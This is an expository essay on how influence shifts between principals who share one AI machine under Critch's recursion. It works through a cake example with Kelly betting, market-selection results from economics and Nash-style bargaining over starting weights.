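### Prediction markets with Kelly bettors

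Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock worked out the same arithmetic for money in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (2012), nine years before Demski's post. In a prediction market, people trade tickets that pay out if some event happens, and the price serves as a joint forecast. If everyone bets by Kelly's formula and takes the price as given, supply equals demand when the price is the average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by wealth. After each outcome, wealth moves between traders by Bayes' rule.

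The market as a whole can learn even if none of the traders do. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 Kelly bettors who started with equal wealth and had fixed, randomly chosen forecasts. The bettors bet repeatedly on an event with a true probability of one half. Over 150 rounds, the price closely followed the share of rounds in which the event had happened, purely because money kept moving to the traders with better forecasts. In one run, the event happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, and by then the richest traders were those with forecasts near two thirds.

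They also show that the market price can't do much worse than the best trader. Their measure of error is log loss, which adds up $\ln(1/q)$ over all rounds, where $q$ is the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. If trader $i$ starts with a share $w_i$ of the wealth, the market's total loss $L$ and the trader's total loss $L_i$ satisfy

$$L\le L_i+\ln\frac{1}{w_i}$$

Trader $i$'s final wealth is $w_i e^{L-L_i}$, which can't exceed the total wealth of 1. Taking logarithms gives the bound, which holds for any sequence of outcomes, including one that an opponent picked to make the market perform badly.

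For two principals with equal starting weights, the average forecast's total loss exceeds the better principal's by at most $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, however long the machine runs. If the machine sees two red cakes, Alice's total loss is 0.21 and the average forecast's is 0.89, a gap of 0.68. The machine's combined model uses this average to predict its next observation, so it will predict nearly as well as the better principal even if no one knows in advance who that is. The guarantee covers only predictions. Bob gets none of either cake, so he doesn't benefit from an accurate joint forecast.

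Beygelzimer and colleagues also note that fractional Kelly betting, in which a bettor stakes a fraction $c$ of the Kelly amount, has the same effect as staking the full amount with a forecast of $cp+(1-c)m$, which lies between the bettor's own forecast $p$ and the market's forecast $m$. If Alice stakes half the Kelly amount, she bets as if she gave red a probability of 0.7. When the simulated traders staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, the price stayed volatile and depended more heavily on recent outcomes, much as the order of the two cakes affected Alice and Bob.

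It is often sensible to move a forecast some way toward the average. In an online contest called ProbabilitySports, the plain average of all forecasts beat 99.7% of participants. But principals should make such adjustments before they sign an agreement, and Critch's theory assumes they have already done so. If Alice's forecast is still 0.9 after she hears Bob out, smaller updates would make the machine adjust influence as if her forecast were 0.7, while it used 0.9 to judge her prospects.

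### Tipping points

Influence moves as it would under Kelly betting, but it is not clear why a principal would want to bet it this way. Kelly's formula suits people who value each doubling of their wealth equally. Demski's earlier post *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* (2021) reviews the usual arguments for the formula and finds that the good ones mostly rely on this assumption. Repeating the bets is not enough to justify the formula, because someone who only wants the most money on average should stake everything on every favourable bet, even though they will almost certainly go broke. If Alice wanted influence in that way, she would stake all of her 0.5 on red and end with an average of 0.9, compared with 0.82 under Kelly betting.

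Alice's share of the cake changes only when her influence crosses one third or two thirds, so neither description fits the effect of her influence. Demski points out that small changes in influence often make no difference to the best policy, but at certain tipping points it changes completely. The FrozenLake machine reached such a point when it turned towards goal 1.

We can see the same effect in the cake example by varying how confident Alice and Bob are. In each row below, they start with equal influence and are equally sure of different colours.

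| Confidence in own colour | Influence of whoever is right | What the robot does | Cake value each expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | Cuts the cake in half | 20 |
| 60% | 0.60 | Cuts the cake in half | 20 |
| 65% | 0.65 | Cuts the cake in half | 20 |
| 70% | 0.70 | Gives it all to whoever is right | 21 |
| 90% | 0.90 | Gives it all to whoever is right | 27 |

Influence moves as soon as confidence exceeds 50%, but the cake doesn't until confidence passes two thirds.

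A selfish bettor would take these thresholds into account. Suppose Alice has influence 0.6 and Bob has 0.4, and they can each stake 0.1 at even odds. If Alice wins, she has 0.7 and gets the whole cake. If she loses, she has 0.5 and still gets half. She should take this bet even if she is almost sure to lose. Bob should refuse it even if he is almost sure to win, since winning gets him no more cake and losing costs him his half. The Kelly stakes depend only on forecasts and current influence, not on the thresholds. Demski concluded that selfish principals would not bet the Kelly stakes.

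### Self-interest or the common good

Demski answers that the bets are altruistic. He imagines "superrational" agents who can somehow solve all their bargaining problems and settle on a Pareto optimal policy. They stake their influence by Kelly's formula because the group would otherwise waste an opportunity, not because each stake is good for the agent who makes it. In Critch's account, by contrast, both sides are happy to bet because each expects to come out ahead.

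A commenter on the post defended the selfish explanation by varying the value of half a cake while keeping the whole cake at 30 and the forecasts at 90%. Before the robot looks, Alice and Bob each expect 27 from the colour policy, so both prefer it to an equal split as long as half a cake is worth less than 27. After the robot sees red, giving Alice everything also scores 27, and an equal split scores whatever half a cake is worth. The robot therefore switches when half a cake is worth 27, which is exactly where Alice and Bob would want it to.

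With other stakes, the robot would switch between splitting the cake and giving it all to one person at the wrong point. If Alice and Bob staked half the Kelly amount, a red cake would leave Alice with 0.7 of the influence, and the robot would split the cake whenever half was worth more than 21. With half a cake worth 25, both would miss out on a bet they wanted. If they staked everything, the robot would give one of them the whole cake even when half was worth 28, and both would have preferred to split it. So the Kelly stakes make sense for selfish people after all, provided they are choosing a whole policy.

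The puzzle comes from treating influence as money. Bob doesn't enjoy the 0.1 of influence he has left after a red cake, and he can't save it. The commenter described that number as a reminder of how badly Bob was willing to be treated in a case he thought unlikely. Near the end, Demski's post similarly compares influence to an exchange rate, which people use in trading but do not spend. A reply accepted the commenter's objection, on the grounds that a Pareto improvement is by definition something every party would selfishly agree to.

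The concession in that reply is slightly too broad, because a Pareto optimal policy need not benefit everyone. Suppose Alice starts with a weight of 0.6 and Bob with 0.4, and half a cake is again worth 20. Alice thinks red is 70% likely, and Bob thinks it is 50% likely. A robot that kept the weights fixed would always cut the cake in half. Under the shifting-weight rule, a red cake raises Alice's influence to 0.68, just enough for her to get all of it. A green cake lowers her influence to 0.47, and the robot cuts the cake in half, so Bob expects to do worse than he would with fixed weights.

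| | Alice, by her beliefs | Bob, by his beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected influence after the observation | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| Expected cake value, shifting weights | 27 | 10 |
| Expected cake value, fixed weights | 20 | 20 |

Bob expects to gain influence but lose half of his cake. Both policies are Pareto optimal here, but Bob would be foolish to accept the shifting weights just because he expects his influence to rise. Another commenter had asked whether Kelly betting could be justified directly, as a series of trades that each benefit everyone. This example shows that it can't always be, if each trade has to be better for both sides than keeping their influence fixed.

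Critch's account is therefore right about the original cake, where both sides gain, but it does not cover every set of starting weights. Demski is right that the rule sometimes requires a principal to accept a shift that is bad for them, but "altruistic" seems the wrong word, since Bob could refuse those starting weights and insist on equal ones, under which the robot would cut the cake in half whatever its colour. Anyone judging such an agreement should look at what each principal expects to get from the whole policy, because their expected influence can be misleading.

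### Learning which values are correct

Critch's second interpretation of the rule takes the combined model's hidden coin literally. Under this interpretation, the machine starts out unsure whose values are correct and becomes more certain as it makes observations. Desai and colleagues likewise describe the machine's belief about the coin as its belief about which utility function is "correct". Critch connects this interpretation with moral realism, the view that moral questions have objectively right answers.

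It is harmless to program the machine as if a coin had decided between Alice and Bob, since the calculations are the same. But Critch calls the coin a fiction because it wrongly describes what the machine has learned. Under the coin model, either Alice is right about the world and the machine ought to pursue her goals, or Bob is right about the world and it ought to pursue his. This leaves out the possibility that Alice predicts well and Bob has the better values. The model links facts to values because each principal submitted one set of beliefs and one utility function together, not because anyone found evidence for the link.

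If Alice and Bob swapped forecasts but kept their tastes, a red cake would shift the robot's priority to Bob, so the same observation would "confirm" the opposite values. If they had agreed about the colour, the robot could have looked at any number of cakes without learning anything about whose values were correct. Its starting estimate of whose values were correct would also have come from the initial weights, which may reflect only who was the tougher negotiator.

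The choice of interpretation could matter when explaining the machine's behaviour to the principal who is losing. On the betting interpretation, Bob gets less because he agreed to a policy that would give him less if the cake was red. The moral interpretation is that he gets less because the evidence has counted against what he wants, but the colour of a cake can't be evidence against what someone wants.

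## Who ends up with influence under different beliefs

A shared machine may make thousands of observations, and how they change each principal's influence in the long run depends on the combination of beliefs. Critch told Filan that the priority of a principal with very inaccurate beliefs "goes down and down", because that principal keeps losing small bets. This happens with some combinations, but with others influence settles at a lasting division or swings back and forth for as long as the machine runs.

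### The drift of influence

Let $p^j_k$ be the probability that principal $j$ gave to the machine's $k$-th observation, given everything that had happened before it. Let $v^j_t$ be $j$'s influence after $t$ observations. Each observation multiplies the ratio between two principals' influence by the ratio of their probabilities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\ln\frac{v^1_t}{v^2_t}=\ln\frac{w^1}{w^2}+\sum_{k=1}^{t}\ln\frac{p^1_k}{p^2_k}$$

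The starting weights enter this sum once, and each observation adds a new term. If the principals make the same forecasts, every added term is zero and influence never changes.

Now suppose that the robot sees a long series of cakes. Each is red with the same true probability, whatever the colours of the others, and each principal sticks to one forecast. Let $q(o)$ be the true probability of observation $o$. The average size of a new term is then

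$$\sum_o q(o)\ln\frac{p^1(o)}{p^2(o)}=D(q\,\|\,p^2)-D(q\,\|\,p^1),\qquad D(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_o q(o)\ln\frac{q(o)}{p(o)}$$

$D(q\,\|\,p)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the forecast $p$ from the truth $q$, is the average extra log loss per observation from using $p$ instead of the true probabilities. It is zero for a perfect forecast and positive for any other.

The drift of the log ratio is the difference between the two divergences. After many observations, the average term will be close to the drift, by the law of large numbers. If the drift is positive, principal 1's influence approaches 1, and if it is negative, principal 2's does. The starting weights can only delay this.

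### One principal is right

Suppose that 90% of cakes are red. Alice still gives red a probability of 0.9, but Bob now gives it 0.6. Alice's divergence is zero and Bob's is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.6}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.4}\approx 0.226$$

The log ratio therefore moves in Alice's favour by 0.226 per cake on average, or about 4.5 over twenty cakes. If Alice and Bob started with equal influence, she would typically have about 92 times his by then. If Bob had started with 100 times Alice's influence, they would be about level.

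The actual result depends on the colours of the cakes. Each red one multiplies Alice's side of the ratio by 1.5, and each green one divides it by 4.

| Red cakes out of 20 | Alice's influence to Bob's | Alice's influence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,325 to 1 | 0.9997 |
| 18 | 92 to 1 | 0.99 |
| 16 | 2.6 to 1 | 0.72 |
| 15 | 1 to 2.3 | 0.30 |

Bob will be ahead after twenty cakes in about 4% of cases, even though Alice's forecast is perfect. A principal whose machine will make only a few observations that matter therefore can't rely much on the long-run result.

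Before the robot starts, Alice and Bob each expect their own influence to grow relative to the other's. The drift is 0.226 in Alice's favour under her beliefs and 0.311 in Bob's favour under his, because he expects 40% of the cakes to be green and each green one would quadruple his influence relative to hers. Each would be almost certain of ending up with nearly all the influence if the series were long enough.

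### Neither principal is right

If the true share of red cakes is 75%, Alice and Bob are both wrong by 15 percentage points, but Alice's divergence is 0.092 and Bob's is 0.050, so Bob gains about 0.042 per cake. After 75 red and 25 green cakes, he would have about 70 times as much influence as Alice.

Alice loses because she was too confident. She gave green cakes a probability of only 0.1, so each one reduces her influence by more than the red ones increase it. The two parties would break even if about 77% of the cakes were red. Someone who judges forecasts by their distance from the true percentage could easily misjudge who will win.

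QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets*, an online economics lecture, simulates a similar case in which two people share a fixed supply of a good. Their shares change exactly as influence does. Each period brings a random number between 0 and 1. One person thinks all values are equally likely, and the other expects mostly high ones. Both are wrong, because a fair coin decides each time which of their distributions the number comes from. The first person's forecast is closer to the truth, with a divergence from it of 0.073, compared with 0.281 for the second person's. After 100 periods, the first person held 92% of the good on average across 10,000 simulated runs.

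In such cases the shifting-weight rule gives more influence to the more accurate forecaster, which can make the group's joint forecast worse. Alice's 0.9 and Bob's 0.6 average to 0.75, which is exactly right. As Bob gains influence, the weighted average moves from 0.75 towards 0.6. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* makes this point about standard models of markets, in which the most accurate trader ends up with all the wealth and opposite biases no longer balance out.

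### The principals are equally wrong

If Alice and Bob have their original forecasts of 0.9 and 0.1 for a red cake, and half of all cakes are red, both divergences are 0.511 and the drift is zero. Each red cake multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by nine, and each green cake divides it by nine. With equal starting weights, the ratio depends only on how many more red cakes than green ones the robot has seen.

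Influence still usually ends up far from one half. A lead of two cakes for either colour makes the ratio of influence 81 to 1. After 100 cakes, there is only an 8% chance that the colours are level. Otherwise, either Alice or Bob has at least 98.8% of the influence.

The log ratio is a random walk without drift, so the lead keeps switching between the principals if the series goes on forever. QuantEcon notes that each person's share then swings between values near 0 and values near 1 and never settles. But a real machine stops at some point, and the lead can take a very long time to switch, so a principal who is behind may not recover before then. Whoever is ahead at the end is ahead by luck.

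### Both principals learn

So far, neither Alice nor Bob has changed their forecast in response to the cakes they saw. Reasonable people would learn from the cakes, and the model allows this because a principal can treat the true share of red cakes as an unknown part of the state.

*The Dynamics of Efficient Asset Trading with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Beker and Espino, 2008) gives an example with two learners. In the cake setting, the equivalent is that Alice starts with a uniform prior, which treats every possible share of red cakes as equally likely, and Bob starts with a Beta(2,2) prior, which favours shares near one half. Bob's density at a share $\theta$ is $6\theta(1-\theta)$, while Alice's is 1 everywhere.

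After $n$ red cakes out of $t$, Alice's probability that the next one is red is $(n+1)/(t+2)$ and Bob's is $(n+2)/(t+4)$. If they start with equal weights, the ratio of Alice's influence to Bob's is

$$\frac{(t+3)(t+2)}{6\,(n+1)(t-n+1)}$$

Suppose that 90% of the cakes are red:

| Cakes seen | Alice's forecast for red | Bob's forecast for red | Alice's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.50 |
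| 10 | 0.833 | 0.786 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 0.892 | 0.885 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.899 | 0.898 | 0.65 |
| Limit | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.65 |

Alice and Bob both learn the truth, and influence settles at about 0.65 for Alice and 0.35 for Bob. Bob was slower to give up the idea that the colours were equally common, and his worse early forecasts still count in the ratio after his later ones have caught up. He still gets half the cake, because the robot splits it evenly unless someone has more than two thirds of the influence. If half the cakes had been red, Bob would have finished ahead, with 0.6 of the influence.

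Beker and Espino prove a general version of this. If all principals know that the observations are independent draws with fixed probabilities, and each principal's prior has a continuous, positive density at the true probabilities, then influence converges. Each principal's final share of influence is proportional to their starting weight times the density of their prior at the true probabilities. When the true share of red cakes is 0.9, these densities are 1 and 0.54, which gives the 0.65 in the table. Before signing, principals could use this formula to calculate the final division of influence for every possible share of red cakes. Principals who agree on equal starting weights may still end up with unequal influence.

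If principals consider only a list of separate possibilities, the probability they give to the true one takes the place of the density. A principal who gives the truth some probability can then lose only a limited amount of influence. Suppose Alice is certain that 90% of cakes are red, while Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of that and a 95% chance that 60% are red. Bob's probability for any series of colours is then at least one twentieth of Alice's. If they start with equal weights, his influence can't fall below 1/21 (just under 5%), however many cakes the robot sees. If he had ruled out 90%, it could have fallen towards zero. A principal who has doubts therefore has good reason to include them in the model they submit, rather than submit a single best guess.

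### Learning too slowly, and learning without settling

A principal who learns the truth can still lose influence. Blume and Easley (2006) found in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* that among people who all learn by Bayes' rule and don't rule out the truth, markets favour those with fewer unknowns to estimate.

Suppose Alice is sure that the share of red cakes is either 60% or 90% and thinks the two equally likely, while Bob has a uniform prior over all shares. If 90% of cakes turn out to be red, both forecasts approach 0.9, but Bob's takes longer because he has more possibilities to rule out. Alice's advantage is about 6.7 to 1 after 100 cakes, 21 to 1 after 1,000 and 67 to 1 after 10,000. It keeps growing slowly, and Bob's influence goes to zero even though his forecasts become almost perfect.

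If the true share had been 80%, Bob would eventually have gained nearly all the influence, because he would have learned the true share and Alice's narrow prior would have kept her from ever learning it. A principal with a broad prior loses some influence to a rival who has already narrowed the question down correctly, but that loss grows slowly and is far smaller than the loss from ruling out the truth.

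Influence can also keep shifting even as the forecasts converge. In another of Beker and Espino's examples, red and green are equally likely, and two people's forecasts approach one half from opposite sides. At the hundredth observation, one person gives red a 47.5% chance and the other gives it 52.5%. By the ten-thousandth, the figures are 49.75% and 50.25%. Each observation shifts influence less than the one before, but the small changes add up, and the ratio of one person's influence to the other's swings without limit. Both people believe that the probabilities change over time, so the convergence result above does not cover them.

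The swings are slow. After 10,000 observations, one principal would typically have about 20 times as much influence as the other. Still, the example shows that influence need not settle as the principals' forecasts get closer.

### Probability zero

In the FrozenLake experiment, Principal 1 permanently lost all influence because it assigned zero probability to a slip that then happened. The divergence term in the drift formula is infinite for such a forecast.

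A party that gives an outcome a small probability instead of zero can recover its influence after that outcome occurs. Suppose Alice gives green a probability of 0.001 and Bob gives it 0.4. A green cake divides her side of the ratio by 400, but twelve red cakes in a row would make up for it. If she had given green zero probability, no number of red cakes could restore her influence after a green one. When 10% of cakes are green, she still loses in the long run, since her divergence is 0.367 and Bob's is 0.226. But she has time to benefit from the machine before then, and she would do well if green cakes were as rare as she thinks.

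*The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) leaves out traders who assign zero probability to possible events, because they would not survive in the market anyway. People who draft an agreement should be more careful, because a zero may come from a slip, a rounding error, or a state that someone forgot to include in the model. The small minimum probability that covers observations nobody expected would also keep a party from losing all its influence through such a mistake.

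### Which predictions count

The shifting-weight rule moves influence toward the principal who better predicted the machine's own inputs. Nothing else the principals know makes any difference, so the one with more accurate beliefs overall does not necessarily gain influence.

Bob might be right about the economy and the climate and still lose nearly all his influence because Alice knows more about how the camera shows colours. A disagreement doesn't change anyone's influence if no observation bears on it, however important it is, as with the dispute about nuts in the cake. If two governments disagree about the effects of a policy fifty years from now, and their machine will run for five, neither can gain influence by being right unless they also predict different things for the next five years.

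Trivial disagreements can shift influence a great deal if the machine tests them often. Suppose Alice's model of the random noise in the camera is better than Bob's by only 0.001 per frame. At 30 frames a second, this adds up to a drift of 108 in an hour, the same as about 480 cakes at 0.226 each. The noise would determine who has priority before the robot had cut many cakes. This is not a fault by the theorem's standard, since both principals expected to win these bets too, but they may not have realised they were making them. They could avoid such bets by, for instance, agreeing beforehand to use the manufacturer's figures for the camera in both models.

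The machine's actions also affect which disagreements it tests, because different actions lead to different observations. For example, if the parties disagree about what is inside an oven, a robot that never opens it won't find out who was right.

A robot following an optimal policy takes the value of a test into account. Suppose it must make an effort to see the colour of the cake. With their original forecasts, Alice and Bob each expect 7 points more from the colour policy than from an equal split, so with equal starting weights the robot should look even if this lowers each of their scores by almost 7 points. If Alice and Bob agreed about the colour, looking would be a waste of effort.

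This can work against a principal who has lost influence. Suppose the robot could check a second room. Bob expects the check to be worth 30 to him, partly because he thinks it will prove him right. Alice expects it to be worth −5 to her. If they have equal influence, checking scores $0.5\times30-0.5\times5=12.5$, so the robot checks the room. If Alice has 0.9 of the influence, checking scores $0.1\times30-0.9\times5=-1.5$, so the robot doesn't check. Bob may therefore never get the observation that would have restored his influence. The long-run results show who predicts better only on the evidence the robot collects, and the principal with the most influence has the most say in what it collects.

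### What economists found about markets

Economists have long asked a similar question about who ends up with wealth. Paul Cootner argued in 1964 that traders who forecast prices better than average would accumulate wealth, so their forecasts would increasingly influence the market price. Blume and Easley recall in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008) that they coined the name "market selection hypothesis" for the broader idea that markets direct resources towards rational decision-makers.

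According to *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (Sandroni, 2000), Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that if all traders save at the same rate, those who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth end up with all of it. If no trader does this, the most accurate forecasters don't necessarily come out ahead. Blume and Easley's traders followed fixed rules for saving and investing, whereas Sandroni studied traders who choose how much to save and what to buy to maximise their own expected utility over time.

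According to Blume and Easley's 2007 survey, *Market Competition and Selection*, Sandroni showed that if some traders in such an economy have correct beliefs and all are equally patient, only those with correct beliefs survive. A trader survives if their consumption doesn't dwindle to nothing. In 2006, Blume and Easley extended the result to every Pareto optimal way of dividing a limited supply of goods. Whether a trader survives depends only on their beliefs and patience, not on their attitude to risk.

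The survey's intuitive explanation is that people with different fixed forecasts expect different long-run frequencies over an infinite series of observations, so each is certain that the futures the other expects won't happen. Each is therefore willing to give up everything in the other's expected futures in exchange for more in their own. At most one of them can be right about the frequencies, and if one is, that person ends up with everything. Alice and Bob would make the same trade over a long enough series of cakes.

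Several conditions have to hold for these results. One is equal patience. Economists describe patience with a discount factor $\beta$, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each period of waiting. In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley give trader $i$ a survival index, and anyone whose index is below the highest one vanishes:

$$s_i=\ln\beta_i-D(q\,\|\,p^i)$$

A more patient trader can therefore drive out a more accurate one. When 75% of cakes are red, Bob's forecast of 0.6 beats Alice's 0.9 by 0.042 per cake. If Bob's discount factor were 0.94 and Alice's 0.99, her patience would give her an advantage of 0.052 per period, and she would drive him out.

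In a shared machine, discounting is part of a principal's utility function. It affects what the principal gets but not how much influence the principal has. If Bob cares very little about what happens in a hundred steps, the machine has little reason to do anything for him then, even if he has most of the influence. Principals who differ in patience should look at how much priority each will have at different times, not just at their influence shares.

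Another condition is that markets are complete, meaning that people can trade on every possible event. Blume and Easley show that when some of these trades are unavailable, tastes can affect who survives, and a trader with incorrect beliefs may win. In one case the survey describes, some traders are too optimistic about an asset and bid up its price. Traders with correct beliefs respond sensibly by consuming more now and saving less, while the optimists save more and end up with the wealth. The survey also notes Sandroni's finding that traders with correct beliefs and logarithmic utility keep an advantage even in incomplete markets.

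This failure does not affect a machine that follows an ex ante Pareto optimal policy. Such a policy can respond to any history of observations, so the principals have in effect already made every trade that the machine could carry out for them. But in simpler schemes, where principals trade influence in a market that offers only a few bets, influence could go to whoever saves the most rather than whoever predicts best.

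These models also assume different preferences from those in the cake example. The economists assume that people need goods ever more urgently as their share approaches zero, so someone with a tiny weight still gets a little. With logarithmic utility, for example, a person's share of the goods equals their influence, as it does in QuantEcon's simulation. In the cake example, Alice and Bob's robot gives nothing to whoever has less than a third of the influence. Depending on their utility function, a principal who shares a machine may therefore lose everything that matters to them long before their influence is close to zero. The models also assume that people maximise expected utility, which a government or a committee may not do.

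### Whether economists had the recursion first

Critch's guess that nobody had combined sequential decisions with disagreement before 2017 seems to be right about AI research but wrong about economics. Beker and Espino describe a planner who divides goods between people with different beliefs, and who needs a method for finding every Pareto optimal plan step by step. Their rule for updating the weights is the shifting-weight rule:

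$$v^i_t\;\propto\;v^i_{t-1}\,p^i_t$$

The symbol $\propto$ means "is proportional to". The planner also values each person's future goods using that person's own beliefs, which is the other main feature of Critch's recursion. Beker and Espino prove that a division is Pareto optimal exactly when their step-by-step procedure produces it. Critch later proved a similar result for policies.

The method appears in a draft from November 2007, ten years before Critch's paper, and the *Journal of Economic Theory* published the final version in 2011. The basic idea is older still, since Blume and Easley's condition for a Pareto optimal division already multiplies each person's fixed weight by the probability that person gave to the history so far. Critch reviews related work on social choice, bargaining and planning with several objectives, but does not mention this literature.

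Critch's theorem covers cases that the economists' results don't. Beker and Espino's planner only hands out goods. Its choices don't affect which events happen next, and everyone sees those events directly. Their step-by-step method also assumes that everyone believes the events are independent draws with fixed probabilities, and that utility adds up over time. Critch's machine changes the world through its actions, sees only part of it, and serves principals whose utility can depend in any way on the whole course of events.

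Because of these differences, principals can use only some of the economists' results. The formula for the influence ratio holds in both settings, and so does the floor on influence for a principal who gives some probability to a rival's model. But the theorems about who survives assume that the evidence does not depend on anyone's actions. A robot that decides which rooms to check violates that assumption, so its principals would have to work out the long-run division of influence for their own case.

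## Choosing the starting weights and dividing the gains

Critch's theorem does not specify the starting weights. Any positive weights lead to a Pareto optimal policy, even weights that one of the principals would never accept. To draw up an agreement, the principals need a way to choose one Pareto optimal outcome.

### What a starting weight decides

For a single cake, with Alice 90% sure of red and Bob 90% sure of green, the frontier has five corners. Each range of starting weights leads to one of them.

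| Alice's starting weight | Red cake | Green cake | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/19 | All to Bob | All to Bob | 0 | 30 |
| 1/19 to 2/11 | Half each | All to Bob | 18 | 29 |
| 2/11 to 9/11 | All to Alice | All to Bob | 27 | 27 |
| 9/11 to 18/19 | All to Alice | Half each | 29 | 18 |
| Above 18/19 | All to Alice | All to Alice | 30 | 0 |

These limits follow from the recursion. A red cake multiplies the ratio of Alice's weight to Bob's by nine, and the robot gives her the whole cake if the resulting ratio exceeds two. She therefore gets a red cake if the ratio starts above 2/9, which means her starting weight is above 2/11. By the same reasoning, Bob gets a green cake if Alice's starting weight is below 9/11.

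Alice and Bob would therefore gain nothing by arguing over whether her weight should be 50% or 70%, because the robot would do the same thing either way. If they shared one forecast, the frontier would have only three corners, at (30, 0), (20, 20) and (0, 30), where the first number is Alice's expected utility and the second is Bob's.

The exact weight matters more when the machine has more decisions to make. If a second cake arrives and the colours differ, the two observations cancel out and both principals return to their starting weights. The robot then splits the second cake only if Alice started with between one third and two thirds of the total weight, so even with two cakes, a narrower range of weights gives the same policy. A machine that makes thousands of decisions can have a frontier with many corners, and small changes in the weights could change what it does.

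### When no weight is enough

Suppose Alice has an outside option worth 28 to her, perhaps because she thinks she could get nearly all of the cake without the robot, and Bob has one worth 20 to him. Alice would reject the colour policy, which gives her only 27. A weight above 9/11 would give her at least 29, but Bob would then expect at most 18 and take his outside option. At exactly 9/11, the two policies tie, so the robot may follow either under the rule.

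Mixing the two policies solves the problem. If the robot follows each with probability one half, Alice expects 28 and Bob expects 22.5. Both policies give Alice the cake if it is red, so the random draw matters only if the cake is green, in which case the robot either splits it or gives it all to Bob.

Critch recognised this gap and ranked it the easiest of the paper's open problems. The weights pick out a flat piece of the frontier, but the principals may want a particular point on it. Critch suggests adjusting the utility functions slightly so that the frontier curves and each pair of weights selects a single point. This won't work for a machine with finitely many deterministic policies, because the attainable set then has finitely many corners whatever utilities the principals assign to outcomes. The adjustment would also have to depend on the machine's action probabilities. It seems simpler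 to write the odds of the draw into the agreement alongside the weights.

Alice and Bob can reach this deal only because they disagree about the colour. If they shared a forecast, any policy worth 28 to Alice would be worth at most 4 to Bob, far below his outside option, and they would not make a deal.

### The Nash bargaining solution

The half-and-half mixture gives Alice exactly what she could have had anyway, so Bob gets all the benefit of the deal. The best-known proposal for sharing such benefits comes from the mathematician John Nash. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, argued that two rational bargainers should choose the outcome with the largest product of gains. If $x$ and $y$ are what Alice and Bob expect from a policy and $d_A$ and $d_B$ are their outside options, they should maximise

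$$(x-d_A)(y-d_B)\qquad\text{subject to } x\ge d_A,\; y\ge d_B$$

If Alice's outside option is 28 and Bob's is 20, the best mixture follows the policy that favours Alice about 64% of the time and the colour policy otherwise. Alice then expects 28.28, a gain of 0.28, and Bob expects 21.25, a gain of 1.25. If both outside options were zero, the product of their gains would be largest at the colour policy, where it is $27\times27=729$.

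Nash derived this rule from four conditions, one of which is part of how the paper defines utility:

- If some other outcome is better for both, they don't choose this one.
- If the attainable gains look the same when the bargainers swap places, both gain the same amount. Nash describes this as equal bargaining skill.
- Multiplying someone's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the outcome.
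- If the bargainers lose some options but can still have the outcome they would have chosen, they still choose it. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The proof starts by measuring each person's utility from their outside option and rescaling so that the point with the largest product of utilities is (1, 1). No attainable point can then have a sum above 2, because mixing a little of it with (1, 1) would give an attainable point with a product above 1. The attainable set therefore fits inside a large square that is symmetric between the two people and has one side on the line where the sum is 2. If everything in the square were attainable, the first two conditions would require (1, 1). Removing the unattainable points leaves (1, 1) available, so by the last condition it is still the choice.

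On these rescaled utilities, (1, 1) has both the highest total and the highest minimum. Someone who wanted to maximise the total would therefore accept it, and so would someone who cared only about the worse-off person.

The solution also implies starting weights. Each principal's weight is inversely proportional to their gain:

$$\frac{w^A}{w^B}=\frac{y-d_B}{x-d_A}$$

For gains of 0.28 and 1.25, this ratio is 4.5, so Alice's weight is 9/11, where the two policies tie. At a corner such as (27, 27), many pairs of weights are suitable, and the formula gives one of them.

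Unlike bargaining over weights, Nash's rule doesn't require a common utility scale. If Alice doubles all her utilities, every product doubles, so the same option still has the largest product. Her implied weight halves relative to Bob's, which cancels the doubling.

Another approach is to rescale everyone's utilities, for instance so that they all vary equally across outcomes, and then add them up. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) shows that this can leave someone worse off than they would be with no deal. In the paper's example, the two players' utilities already vary equally, and both players get 0 if each acts for their own benefit. The outcome with the highest total gives the first player −1 and the second 3, so the first player would have no reason to take part.

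### Rival rules and unequal power

*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* gives the main alternative to Nash's solution. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975) replaced Nash's conditions with different ones and showed that these also lead to a unique solution. Treutlein describes the rule as giving each party the same fraction of the distance from their outside option to the best result they could get.

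The two rules differ when one person's best result improves. Suppose Alice and Bob share a forecast and have outside options of zero, but Alice values a whole cake at 40 instead of 30. Nash's rule still has the robot cut the cake in half. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, Alice gets the whole cake with a one-in-seven chance and half otherwise, which raises her expected utility to 22.9 and lowers Bob's to 17.1. Some people find this fairer because Alice has more to gain. Treutlein disagrees, arguing that dividing gains equally only makes sense if people share a common currency, such as money.

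The rules also differ if two of three principals have the same goal. In another of Treutlein's examples, Nash's rule devotes two thirds of the surplus to the shared goal, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's devotes half. Treutlein counts this in Nash's favour, on the grounds that two people should count for more than one. In a contract between companies, though, a company could exploit Nash's rule by negotiating as two subsidiaries to get a larger share.

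Weights inside the product can close the loophole. In the weighted version, each gain has an exponent, and the exponents sum to one:

$$(x-d_A)^{\alpha}(y-d_B)^{1-\alpha}$$

A company that splits in two would then also have to split its exponent. According to the economists Anbarci and Sun, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed this version in 1972, and Ehud Kalai justified it more simply in 1977, using Nash's conditions without symmetry. The exponents can represent unequal bargaining power. For the original cake, with both outside options at zero, any $\alpha$ between 2/11 and 9/11 still gives the colour policy.

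### Outside options as threats

Nash assumed that neither bargainer could affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. That assumption fails for two nations that might race to build rival AI systems, because each nation's outside option depends on what the other would do if the talks broke down. A nation could also improve its bargaining position by threatening to do something harmful.

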